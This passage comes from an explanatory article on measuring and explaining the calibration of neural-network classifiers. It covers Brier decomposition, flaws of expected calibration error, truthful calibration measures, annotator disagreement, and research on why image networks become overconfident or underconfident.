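Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

When a model states only a few different probabilities, each part of the Brier score is easy to compute. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between a stated probability and how often the event occurred in the cases given that probability. Discrimination is the average squared gap between those observed frequencies and the base rate. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, so it does not depend on the forecasts.

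In both A and B, the groups have frequencies of 0.8 and 0.2 and the base rate is 0.5, so discrimination is 0.3² = 0.09 and uncertainty is 0.25. A has no miscalibration, so its score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16. B's predictions each differ from the group's frequency by 0.19, so its miscalibration is 0.19² = 0.036 and its score is 0.036 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.196.

The split also helps compare the solar flare forecasts, for which uncertainty was 0.211. The best forecaster, the US agency NOAA, had a miscalibration of 0.006 and a discrimination of 0.073. ASSA was almost as well calibrated, at 0.007, but its discrimination was only 0.035. MCSTAT discriminated better than ASSA, at 0.052, but scored worse overall because its miscalibration was 0.034. Perfect recalibration would have lowered MCSTAT's score to 0.159 and ASSA's only to 0.177, so MCSTAT's forecasts contained more useful information despite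 their worse score.

### Errors that cancel and errors that are only noise

Most of ECE's faults come from the bins. Suppose one bin covers confidences from 0.6 to 0.8. Half of its predictions have a confidence of 0.62 and an accuracy of 0.78, and the other half have a confidence of 0.78 and an accuracy of 0.62. Every confidence is off by 0.16, and the model is right more often when its confidence is lower. But the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE.

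Narrower bins would separate the two halves, but each bin would hold fewer cases, so chance alone would produce larger gaps between confidence and accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated model has 25 predictions in a bin, each with a 0.8 probability of being correct, the share correct has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 25) = 0.08 and differs from 0.8 by about 0.06 on average. If all the bins are like this one, the model gets an ECE of about 0.06 even though it is perfectly calibrated. With 2,500 predictions per bin, its ECE would be about 0.006. An ECE therefore means little unless we know the size of the test set and the number of bins.

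Thompson and Desai, of the UK's National Physical Laboratory, simulated perfectly calibrated models by drawing each "true" class from the model's own stated probabilities. With ten bins, ECE fell towards zero as the number of predictions rose from 10,000 to 10 million. The uncertainty calibration error, which compares the error rate with the entropy of the probabilities (a measure of how evenly they are spread over the classes), levelled off above zero. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore appear miscalibrated on this measure, however many predictions were used.

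A tiny change in a model's probabilities can cause a large change in its ECE, and more data does not fix this. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) shows this with two equally common inputs, one always negative and one always positive. (Like most theory for two classes, the example uses the probability of the positive class rather than the confidence.) A model that gives both inputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. If it instead gives the negative input 0.49 and the positive input 0.51, it is slightly better, but the ECE computed without bins rises from 0 to 0.49. Bins of equal width don't solve the problem, because the result then depends on the number of bins. If the number is odd, both values fall in the middle bin and the binned ECE is 0, but if it is even, a boundary at 0.5 separates them and the binned ECE is 0.49.

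Real networks can have the same problem because they rarely give two inputs exactly the same probability. Błasiok and colleagues cite two empirical studies in which changing the number of bins changed which of two models looked better calibrated.

### Better bins, or none

*On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) distinguishes bins of equal width from bins that hold equal numbers of predictions, which many papers call equal-mass bins. With five equal-mass bins, the spam filter would have 200 emails in each, instead of 100 in the lowest band and 450 in the highest. No bin would be nearly empty, and the crowded top of the scale would be divided more finely. But bins become wide where predictions are sparse, and errors can cancel within them. The analyst still has to choose the number of bins, and Dimitriadis and colleagues quote a warning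 that this choice makes it possible to "fudge results", on purpose or not.

Debiased estimates subtract the part of the measured gap between confidence and accuracy that chance would produce. The arithmetic is simplest for squared gaps. In a bin of n predictions with the same confidence, the expected measured squared gap is the true squared gap plus a(1 − a)/n, where a is the true accuracy. We can estimate the second term from the bin and subtract it. If 18 of 25 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are correct, the squared gap is 0.08² = 0.0064 and the estimated noise is 0.72 × 0.28 / 24 = 0.0084, which leaves −0.002. A true squared gap can't be negative, but keeping negative estimates leaves the average over many bins unbiased. The correction doesn't help detect errors that cancel within a bin.

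The CORP reliability diagram, which Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend, sets its bins from the data. It assumes only that the frequency of positive outcomes should not fall as the score rises. The method sorts the cases by score and starts with each case as its own group, with an outcome of 0 or 1. It merges neighboring groups whenever the first has a higher average outcome than the second, until the averages never fall. The six emails used to draw the ROC curve had scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and their outcomes were 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. Only the third and fourth are out of order. Merging them gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, and the diagram plots these values against the original scores.

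The merged values can also be used to split the Brier score into parts without choosing bins. Miscalibration is the amount by which the score falls when the merged values replace the original ones. Here it falls from 0.145 to 0.083, so miscalibration is 0.062. Six emails are far too few to trust that drop, because the merged values fit the noise as well as the signal. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore draw a band around the diagonal that contains 90% of the curves a calibrated model would produce. The curves for NOAA and ASSA lay mostly inside the band.

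CORP can understate calibration errors when its assumption is false. In the example with cancelling errors, it would merge the two halves and plot both at 0.70. The plot would reveal miscalibration that the single bin hid completely, but it would show gaps of 0.08 where the real ones are 0.16.

### Distance from calibration

Błasiok and colleagues argue that researchers had been inventing calibration measures without saying what the measures should approximate. They propose the *distance from calibration*, which is the smallest average change to a model's predictions that would make it perfectly calibrated. In their two-input example, moving the predictions 0.49 and 0.51 to 0.5 takes an average change of 0.01, so the distance is 0.01, while ECE was 0.49. If predictions can depend only on the two risk groups, the calibrated model nearest to model B is A, at a distance of 0.19, which is also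 B's ECE.

Unlike ECE, which can jump when predictions change slightly, the distance changes by no more than the average change in the predictions, according to *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025).

Calibration distance is hard to compute. It depends on which inputs received which predictions, and an evaluator often has only the predictions and the outcomes. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that computing the distance exactly is NP-hard in general, so a fast method is unlikely to exist. It also shows that the number of samples needed to estimate the distance grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible inputs, which is enormous for photographs.

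So evaluators need a stand-in. *Smooth calibration error* gives every prediction v a weight w(v) between −1 and 1, multiplies it by the error y − v, averages the results, and takes the largest average that any permitted weighting can achieve:

smCE = max over w of the average of w(v) × (y − v)

The weights on two predictions can differ by no more than the predictions themselves do. Predictions of 0.49 and 0.51 can therefore have weights at most 0.02 apart, which makes the smooth calibration error in the two-input example about 0.005. Without this limit, the formula would give ECE.

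Błasiok and colleagues prove that smooth calibration error is within a factor of two of the smallest distance from calibration consistent with the predictions and outcomes. The true distance can be much larger, up to roughly the square root of that smallest distance, and they prove that no measure based only on predictions and outcomes can do fundamentally better. A tiny smooth calibration error is therefore good evidence that the true distance is small, but not necessarily as small as the error itself.

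The same work offers a simple repair for binned ECE, which is to add the bin width. The sum is an upper bound on the distance from calibration. For the bin with cancelling errors, the bound is 0 + 0.2 = 0.2. The actual distance is 0.08, since replacing both confidences with 0.70 would make the model calibrated. The bound is loose, but much less misleading than the binned ECE of 0.

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2023), in *Smooth ECE*, turned the theory into a reliability diagram. They average the errors of neighbouring predictions with bell-shaped weights, then compute the ECE of the smoothed curve. Users do not have to set the width of the bell. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* explains that the method searches for the width that equals the resulting error, so it smooths more when the model is worse calibrated. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration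 of Machine Learning Models* (2024) objects that the diagram leaves out sharpness, meaning how far the probabilities spread from the base rate. In its experiments, this omission made it harder to choose between two recalibration methods.

### Measures that reward a false forecast

Even with smoothing, a model can look better calibrated by stating less accurate probabilities. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) introduced the requirement that a calibration measure be *truthful*, meaning that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the lowest expected error by stating them.

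ECE fails this test badly. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) considers cases whose true probabilities are all different and lie between 1/3 and 2/3. With 10,000 such cases, a model that predicts every probability correctly has an ECE of at least 1/3 if we compute it without bins, because each prediction is compared with a single outcome, which is either 0 or 1. A model that predicts 0.5 every time has an expected ECE of about 0.004. Even a model that always predicts slightly more than 0.5, and is therefore miscalibrated, gets a lower ECE than the correct model.

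Binning reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The truthful model spreads its predictions over many bins, each with its own noise, while the constant model puts them all in one. With 25 bins, the truthful model's noise is about five times the constant model's. Hartline and colleagues prove that smooth calibration error and distance from calibration have the same weakness, because replacing all of a model's predictions with their average never increases either measure, whatever the outcomes.

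A developer who trains twenty versions of a network and keeps the one with the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) will tend to favour versions whose probabilities carry less information, even without intending to cheat.

The Brier score is truthful, but it cannot serve as a calibration measure because it is not always zero for calibrated models. Model A is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.16. Hartline and colleagues constructed the averaged two-bin error, which is truthful and is zero for calibrated models. For each boundary between 0 and 1, it splits the predictions into two groups, adds up the differences between predictions and outcomes in each group, and squares each total. It then adds the two squares, divides by the square of the number of cases, and averages the result over all possible boundaries. On our 1,000 patients, it is 0 for model A and 0.018 for model B.

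The formula omits a step in the standard squared ECE, which divides each bin's squared total by the number of predictions in the bin. That division lets a forecaster reduce the noise by putting predictions into fewer bins. Without it, the noise adds up to the same expected amount however the forecaster spreads the predictions, and only real bias can raise the expected error.

*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to many classes and tested it on CIFAR-100. The researchers followed image networks through training and recalibrated each saved version. With the usual confidence-based error, switching between 5 and 2,000 bins reversed the relation between calibration and accuracy, so more accurate networks could look worse calibrated. With 5,000 test images, 2,000 bins hold an average of 2.5 images each. The truthful errors gave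 much the same ranking for every number of bins.

This stability also arises because truthful errors do not measure calibration alone. For a calibrated model, the expected value of a truthful error is proportional to a proper score such as the Brier score, so it ranks nearly calibrated networks largely by how well they predict, which may be what a developer wants. Lu and colleagues also limit their guarantee to nearly calibrated models and warn that it may not hold for language models after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

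Forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast can game the measure in another way. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecaster facing three blocks of days. Rain is a coin flip in the first block, impossible in the second and certain in the third. If each block lasts 100 days and it rains on 54 days of the first, an honest forecaster, who says 50% throughout that block, has an ECE of 0.013. A strategic forecaster keeps saying 50% for eight days of the second block. It has then rained on 54 of the 108 days with a 50% forecast, so the ECE is exactly 0.

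Gokul and colleagues prove that no measure for sequential forecasts can remove every incentive to lie while still separating calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters. This matters little in practice, because they also construct measures for which the possible gain from lying shrinks almost exponentially with the number of forecasts. Their impossibility result does not apply to an ordinary test set, where the model makes all its predictions before it receives any outcomes.

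### Groups and cases behind one score

Even a perfect measurement of average calibration can miss serious errors within groups. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 30% risk of a disease, and 300 of them have it. The model is calibrated for these patients as a whole. But if 900 of them belong to a group in which 28% have the disease, and the other 100 belong to a group in which 48% do, the model underestimates the smaller group's risk by 18 percentage points.

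*Multicalibration* requires a model to be calibrated within every one of a large collection of groups, which may overlap: women, people over 70, women over 70 and so on. Błasiok and colleagues trace the idea to 2018 work on fairness. Checking it takes a lot of data. With 20 groups and 10 bins, there are 200 gaps to estimate. If each estimate uses 25 cases, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically show a gap of about 0.06 for probabilities near 0.8, so some groups will look miscalibrated by chance. The requirement also covers only the groups that someone thought to include.

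*Grouping loss* also measures differences that averaging hides, but it doesn't require specifying groups. It is the average squared difference between each case's true probability and the frequency among all cases with the same score. The filter in the first section is right on 99% of easy emails and 61% of hard ones, all at a confidence of 0.8, so its grouping loss is 0.19² = 0.036. This adds as much to the Brier score as model B's miscalibration does, even though the filter's point on the reliability diagram is exactly on the diagonal.

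We could calculate this only because the example supplies the true probabilities. In practice, an evaluator can split the cases that share a score by their other features and see whether the frequencies differ between the groups. If they differ by more than chance would explain, there is some grouping loss. Finding no such difference is only weak evidence that there is no grouping loss, since another split might have revealed it.

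### When annotators disagree

All these measures compare predictions with a correct label, but some inputs do not have one. For example, dermatologists can disagree about whether a mole in a photograph is malignant. Most datasets record only the majority vote in such cases.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, tested how this affects calibration. They measured ECE against the voted label and against labels drawn at random from the annotators' distribution, averaged over 100 draws. The second measurement compares the model's confidence with how often a randomly chosen expert would agree with it.

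Their first experiment used artificial points in three clusters. The outer clusters had undisputed labels. In the middle cluster, 70% of annotators would choose one class and 30% another, so the vote always went to the same class. The researchers trained a small network on the voted labels and recalibrated it on voted labels in three standard ways. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one fitted number, Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy in its bin.

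| Recalibration | ECE against voted labels | ECE against annotators |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25% | 6.26% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.11% | 9.64% |
| Platt scaling | 0.68% | 9.70% |
| Histogram binning | 1.32% | 9.65% |

All three methods improved the network's result on the usual test but made it worse at predicting what an expert would say. The cause is clear in the middle cluster, where the voted label is always the same. A confidence near 1 fits that label best, but only 70% of experts agree with it. Temperature scaling divided the logits by 0.62, which raised the network's confidence. If the clusters are equal in size, an error of 0.3 on a third of the points gives an ECE of 10%, close to what Tao and colleagues measured.

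The researchers then tested the correction on four benchmarks of images and text, fitting it to the full distribution of annotators' labels. Their best method reduced the ECE against annotators by 55 to 87% compared with ordinary temperature scaling. A version that used only the voted labels reduced it by 9 to 77%. For fitting a temperature, a single randomly chosen annotation per example worked about as well as the full distribution, which helps because collecting many opinions is expensive. Two of the benchmarks, CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI, contain real disagreement between people. For the other two, both sets of skin images, the researchers simulated disagreement from information about how clinicians confuse diagnoses, so those results depend on how realistic the simulation is.

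Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) reject ECE as their main measure in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* because it covers only the most likely class. They instead compare the model's full list of probabilities with the annotators' distribution. Tao and colleagues keep ECE, arguing that it describes the overconfidence a user would experience. They also report the Brier score and log loss, which seems a sensible compromise.

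People also disagree about labels outside medicine. Pavlovic and colleagues asked 480 people to label handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection often treated as solved, and the answers varied for 40% of the images in their sample. For artificial digits made to be ambiguous, answers varied for 81% of the images, and the new majority label differed from the original label about a third of the time. Each image received about six annotations. If 80% of all people would read an image as a 7, the share among six annotators has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, so the annotations give only a rough estimate of how people overall would label any single image.

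## Why do classifiers become overconfident, and are newer ones better?

Much of the overconfidence in neural networks comes from how developers train them. Training usually minimizes log loss, also called *cross-entropy*, on the training data. This loss can keep falling after the network classifies every training example correctly, because greater confidence in the correct answers lowers it further. Designs and training methods have changed a lot since 2017, and some recent image classifiers are underconfident instead.

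### How training raises confidence

With two classes, the softmax depends only on the difference between the two logits. If z is the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other class, then

probability of the correct class = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

loss = ln(1 + exp(−z))

When the logit z is 2.2, the probability is 0.90 and the loss is 0.105. Doubling z to 4.4 raises the probability to 0.988 and cuts the loss to 0.012. The predicted class is the same at both values, so accuracy does not change. The loss keeps falling as z grows but never reaches zero. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, it can therefore reduce the loss further by scaling up the weights in its last layer. Guo and colleagues proposed this in 2017 as the reason large networks tend to be overconfident.

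Very high confidence is justified on the training data, because every prediction is now correct, but it becomes a problem on new cases. Suppose a spam filter correctly classifies all of its training emails but only 80% of its test emails. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose all its logits have the same size.

| Size of logit | Confidence | Training loss (100% correct) | Test loss (80% correct) |
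|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.500 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.545 |
| 4.4 | 0.988 | 0.012 | 0.892 |
| 8.8 | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | 1.760 |

The training algorithm uses only the training loss, which falls with each row of the table. The test loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.80 and more than triples by the last row.

The pressure towards higher confidence weakens as training goes on. If p is the probability of the correct class, the slope of the loss has size 1 − p, which is 0.10 at a confidence of 0.90 and 0.012 at 0.988. The slope never reaches zero, so longer training can keep raising confidence. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports that networks were better calibrated early in training and became overconfident as it continued. It tested older image networks (ResNet and DenseNet), the newer vision transformer, and the language models Llama and Qwen. The paper proposes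 keeping a copy of the early model and penalizing later predictions that move away from that copy's predictions. This method beat earlier ones in the paper's own tests on eight models and six datasets.

### Why a proper loss does not prevent this

Classifiers trained on log loss can produce wrong probabilities even though log loss is a proper scoring rule. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) explain in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that a proper scoring rule guarantees correct probabilities only at the minimum of the loss with infinite data, and that in practice the guarantee fails because of overfitting and model mismatch.

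Overfitting can make a classifier overconfident. Suppose 80% of emails with a certain wording are spam. If the training data contain 1,000 of these emails and the model has to give them all the same probability of being spam, the average loss is lowest at about 0.8. If the data contain only one and it happens to be spam, the loss on that email is lowest at a probability of 1. A large network trained on photographs is nearly always in the second situation, because hardly any photograph appears twice and the network has enough weights to fit each label separately.

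Model mismatch means that no setting of the weights gives the true probabilities. A logistic model with one input, for example, produces an S-shaped curve that approaches 1 as the input grows. If the true frequency levels off at 0.9, the model will be overconfident for large enough inputs, however much data the developer collects.

*A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) found the gap between training data and new data outside classification, in models that reconstruct 3D scenes from images and give a confidence for each pixel. When the researchers trained the part that outputs the confidence to the optimum of its loss, it was calibrated on the training frames but overconfident on held-out ones. Training for longer did not fix this.

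Training can also leave a network underconfident, at least for a while. *ProSelfLC* (2022) followed networks trained on data with many wrong labels. Early on, their accuracy was much higher than their confidence, and the gap was larger with 40% label noise than with 20%. It was widest after about 21,000 training steps, when the networks started to fit the wrong labels. This is likely because, if 40% of the labels on similar pictures are wrong, the loss is lowest at a confidence of around 0.6, even though the most common label is still correct.

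### What Guo and colleagues varied in 2017

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. Twelve years later, Guo and colleagues were surprised to find that this no longer held. One of their image networks, a 32-layer Wide ResNet tested on CIFAR-100, had an average confidence of 87% but an accuracy of 72%. To investigate why, they varied four features of neural networks that had changed since 2005.

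*Depth and width.* They trained ResNets with different numbers of layers on CIFAR-100, then trained 14-layer ResNets with different numbers of filters per layer. Larger networks could make fewer classification errors, but they had substantially higher ECE. Even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated.

*Batch normalization* rescales the values passed between layers to keep their distribution steadier during training. Adding it to a six-layer network slightly improved accuracy but made calibration worse, at both low and high learning rates.

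*Weight decay* is a penalty on large weights. The best image networks of 2015 used about a tenth as much of it as those of earlier years. When Guo and colleagues increased the penalty in a 110-layer ResNet, calibration kept improving well past the point where accuracy was best. A developer who sets weight decay by accuracy alone will therefore tend to choose too little for good calibration.

The weight decay result fits the mechanism described above, because a penalty on weights limits the size of the logits. In a model with a single weight and an input of 1, the logit z equals the weight. Adding a penalty of 0.0227 × z² to the loss puts the minimum at z = 2.2, so training stops at a confidence of 0.90 instead of pushing it towards 1.

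Guo and colleagues also tracked a 110-layer ResNet during training. At epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), they cut the learning rate to a tenth of its previous value, and both the test error and the test log loss dropped at once. After that, the log loss rose while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. They concluded that the network gained "better classification accuracy at the expense of well-modeled probabilities". So a developer who keeps the version with the lowest error on held-out data will get a more accurate but more overconfident network than one who keeps the version with the lowest log loss.

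They said they could not claim causality. Changing a network's depth also changes how completely it fits the training data and how training proceeds, so the experiments do not isolate one cause. Most of the evidence also came from a few convolutional designs, which process images by sliding small filters across them. Later papers often omitted these qualifications. As recently as 2026, Tao and colleagues cited the work as establishing that modern, highly accurate networks are systematically overconfident.

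### Overconfidence without a large network

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that, under certain assumptions, even a small model with plenty of training data can be overconfident, so memorizing the data is not the whole explanation. They studied logistic regression, which multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds the products to get one logit, and converts the logit into a probability with the S-shaped function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

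They prove that a fitted logistic model is overconfident at every confidence level between 0.5 and 1, even when the data come from a logistic model and the number of examples n is many times the number of weights d. The error is roughly proportional to d/n, so doubling n while keeping d fixed roughly halves it.

The reason is that the fitted weights always differ somewhat from the true ones. Write w for the list of true weights and ŵ for the fitted list, and let θ be the angle between them. Among cases to which the fitted model gives probability p, the true frequency is the average, over a standard normal variable Z, of

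σ( (‖w‖ / ‖ŵ‖) × cos θ × σ⁻¹(p) + sin θ × ‖w‖ × Z )

Here ‖w‖ is the length of w, and σ⁻¹(p) is the logit that gives probability p. The first term means the true logit is on average smaller than the fitted one, by a factor that depends on the angle and on how much longer the fitted weights are than they should be. The second term means cases with the same fitted logit have different true logits, because the fitted weights point in a slightly wrong direction.

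Suppose the true weights have length 2, the fitted weights have the same length, and cos θ is 0.95. When the fitted model gives a probability of 0.90, its logit is 2.20. The true logits for these cases average 2.09, with a standard deviation of 0.62, and the true frequency is about 0.875. The lower average logit explains about half of the drop. The other half occurs because σ flattens as it rises, so a true logit below the average lowers the probability more than an equally distant one above the average raises it. If the fitted weights are also 10% too long, the true frequency at the same predicted probability falls to about 0.85.

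The proof assumes that the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, the true model is logistic, training applies no penalty to the weights, and d grows in proportion to n. The last assumption matters most for the claim that the error is always in the same direction. In classical statistics, d stays fixed while n grows, and the fitted model is about as likely to be underconfident as overconfident at a given level. Bai and colleagues argue that proportional growth is more realistic, which seems fair for models with many features but less so for a clinical score with five. They also note that penalizing the weights generally reduces the error.

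Whether a classifier is overconfident also depends on the shape of σ. Bai and colleagues extend the result to any smooth, symmetric function that flattens for positive logits as σ does, but they also construct a different function for which the fitted classifier is underconfident over a range of probabilities.

When there are more weights than examples and the training data can be separated perfectly, logistic regression has no finite solution, so the weights grow without limit and the outputs approach 0 or 1. This is the simplest case of the runaway logits in the first table. The theorem shows a milder source of overconfidence that remains when data are plentiful, but we can't infer from it how much of a deep network's overconfidence comes from that source.

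### The weights a network starts with

More recently, Cheon and Paik (2024) argued in *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration* that networks are overconfident from the outset because developers normally start training with random weights. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in April 2026 as *Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration*.

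An untrained network with ten classes should be right about 10% of the time, so a calibrated one would have a confidence of about 0.1. But random weights produce unequal logits, which the softmax turns into unequal probabilities. If the ten logits are spread like typical draws from a standard normal distribution, the largest probability is about 0.32. Cheon and Paik found confidence above chance in untrained networks, and a bias towards particular classes.

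Their remedy is to train the network briefly on noise before ordinary training on real data. At each step, the network receives new images made of random pixels, each paired with a random label. Since the labels have nothing to do with the images, the best it can do is give all ten classes a probability of 0.1. Its confidence falls to about chance level, and it also falls on real photographs that the network has not yet trained on.

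The preprint's main experiments used simple networks with two to six layers and 256 units per hidden layer. The researchers trained them on between 500 and 32,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Without the noise stage, networks were overconfident in most conditions, especially when they were deep and had little data. The noise stage reduced ECE in all the conditions tested, with the largest reductions in deep networks trained on small datasets. It also raised accuracy.

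The researchers compared ten six-layer networks with the noise stage and ten without, all trained on 4,000 images. The noise stage significantly reduced the gap between average confidence and accuracy (p < 0.001). The remaining gap was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.43), but ten networks are too few to show that it had disappeared. The networks with the noise stage were still better calibrated when compared with the others at the point where both had reached the same accuracy. They also gave lower confidence to pictures of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes.

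These results make it plausible that the starting weights contribute to overconfidence, but they do not establish the preprint's claim that random initialization is *the* underlying cause. Cross-entropy pushes any network that fits its training data towards larger logits, whatever its starting weights. Developers also often begin with a network already trained on a large dataset and replace only its last layer with random weights. Cheon and Paik did not test whether a noise stage would help in that case. They acknowledge that they used small networks and simple tasks, although they are confident that the results will carry over to large networks.

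KAIST's *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure”*, the press release from the researchers' university, is more careful about the cause, saying random initialization "may be" fundamental. But its claims about applications go well beyond the experiments. It links initial overconfidence to false statements by generative AI, suggests a route to "meta-cognition", and says the method is expected to apply to the initialization of nearly all deep learning models. The preprint's discussion contains similar hopes, but its experiments included no language model. They measured confidence on small pictures, and lower confidence on house numbers is far from showing that a system can recognize its own ignorance.

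### Better-calibrated image networks in 2021

In 2021, Minderer and colleagues at Google checked whether the 2017 pattern still held for the many newer designs. They evaluated 180 image classifiers from 16 families on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and on altered versions of it. The families included AlexNet, from 2012, and BiT, a ResNet with extensive pretraining. The vision transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer were the two families that were not convolutional. ViT divides an image into patches and processes them with a design first made for language, and MLP-Mixer is built from simpler layers.

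In newer classifiers, high accuracy no longer implied poor calibration. ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT were both more accurate and better calibrated than AlexNet and the networks that Guo and colleagues studied. CLIP, which classifies photographs using class names and without training on ImageNet labels, was also well calibrated for its accuracy.

One network can have a higher ECE than another simply because its logits are all somewhat too large. Minderer and colleagues therefore also compared the models after temperature scaling, which corrects that fault. The newest designs were still better calibrated than the older ones, and differences between families became clearer. At any given accuracy, for example, ViT models were better calibrated than BiT models.

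Larger networks tended to be slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones of the same family, as in 2017, but they were also more accurate. Size could not explain the differences between families, because making a BiT model larger or smaller never gave it ViT's combination of accuracy and calibration.

The amount of pretraining data had no consistent effect on calibration when Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, a smaller model had ECEs of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185, and a larger one had 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236. Longer pretraining made models more accurate but worse calibrated. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) had reported large calibration gains from pretraining in every experiment. The results are compatible, because the 2019 experiments compared pretrained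 networks with networks trained from scratch, while all the BiT models had some pretraining. Pretraining may improve calibration a good deal, with little further gain from a larger pretraining set.

Minderer and colleagues ruled out model size and pretraining data as explanations, so they suggested that architecture was a major influence on calibration. They speculated that moving away from convolutions helped. However, architectures also differ in training methods that they did not vary separately.

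### Underconfident networks in 2025

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports a different pattern in three later networks, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers. BEiT and EVA are transformers whose pretraining includes reconstructing hidden parts of images. The researchers compared all three on ImageNet with a ResNet, a ViT and a Swin Transformer, which they treated as the traditional group.

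The newer networks were more accurate, but their ECE was higher because they were underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while ViT had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. If ConvNeXt's confidence was too low in every bin, its average confidence was about 77%. A clinic using an underconfident network would send more scans to a doctor than necessary.

Hekler and colleagues present this as contradicting the 2021 finding that accuracy and calibration had improved together. Much of the conflict disappears after recalibration. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and ViT's from 0.038 to 0.021, so ConvNeXt, the more accurate network, ended up better calibrated as well. Most of ConvNeXt's error therefore came from logits that were too small by the same factor. Temperature scaling did little for the Swin Transformer, but two more flexible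 corrections, based on isotonic regression and splines, did better than temperature scaling on every network.

The two studies used broadly similar measurements. Both took their main results from ImageNet's validation images and calculated ECE with equal-mass bins (100 in 2021 and 15 in 2025). They differed mainly in the networks they tested. Minderer and colleagues could follow trends across many sizes within a family, while Hekler and colleagues had one network of each of six designs. Three underconfident networks are enough to refute the idea that modern classifiers are always overconfident, but not to establish a trade-off between accuracy and calibration.

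Hekler and colleagues did not investigate why the newer networks were underconfident, but they list architecture, the scale and diversity of pretraining data, and training methods such as data augmentation and regularization as possible causes. Label smoothing, for example, is a form of regularization that replaces the target of 1 for the correct class with a lower number such as 0.9 and shares the rest among the other classes. The cross-entropy loss is then lowest at a confidence of about 0.9 instead of at an infinite logit. On easy images that a network gets right 99% of the time, a confidence of 0.9 is too low. Testing whether this explains ConvNeXt's result would take an experiment that changes one part of the training at a time.

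### When the images change

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model is used on and the data it was trained on. Minderer and colleagues tested the effect of such shifts with ImageNet-C, which contains ImageNet photographs altered by blur, pixelation and other corruptions at five levels of severity. Classification and calibration errors generally rose with severity, though calibration worsened more slowly for ViT and MLP-Mixer than for other model families. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones under shift, but worse calibrated on ordinary images.

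Hekler and colleagues also used ImageNet-C, with 19 types of corruption. As severity increased, ECE rose steadily in the traditional networks but fell in the newer ones, even though their accuracy dropped as expected. On ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected by the original method, ECE dropped by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the traditional ones. ImageNet-A is much harder because its photographs were selected because a ResNet misclassified them. On this dataset, the traditional networks became far worse calibrated, while the newer ones changed little and ConvNeXt improved slightly.

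Part of this apparent robustness comes from two errors cancelling. Shift usually lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence, which worsens an overconfident network's calibration but can improve an underconfident one's. Hekler and colleagues give this explanation themselves, but add that the newer networks' confidence also moved less relative to their accuracy, so cancellation does not fully explain the result.

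Recalibrating a network on one kind of image can make its confidence less accurate on another. Suppose a network is 86% accurate on clear photographs with an average confidence of 77%, and 66% accurate on blurred ones with an average confidence of 65%. Fitting a temperature on the clear photographs correctly raises confidence there to 86%. If the same temperature raises confidence on the blurred ones to 75%, the network goes from one percentage point underconfident on them to nine points overconfident.

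| Images | Accuracy | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 86% | 77% | 86% |
| Blurred | 66% | 65% | 75% |

The figures are invented, but EVA behaved this way. At the two highest levels of corruption, temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 and 0.034, and all the other corrections raised it too. They did so even on ImageNet-V2, where the shift is moderate. Recalibration helped ConvNeXt on ImageNet-V2 but hurt it on ImageNet-A. ResNet and ViT, which were not underconfident to begin with, improved on both. After recalibration, the newer networks still had lower ECEs than the traditional ones, including under severe shift.

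Recalibrating ConvNeXt is clearly worthwhile if a developer expects images like the held-out data. If the images may be much worse, recalibration removes the margin against overconfidence that the model's original underconfidence provides. The next section explains how to fit and choose a correction.

### Different results on medical images

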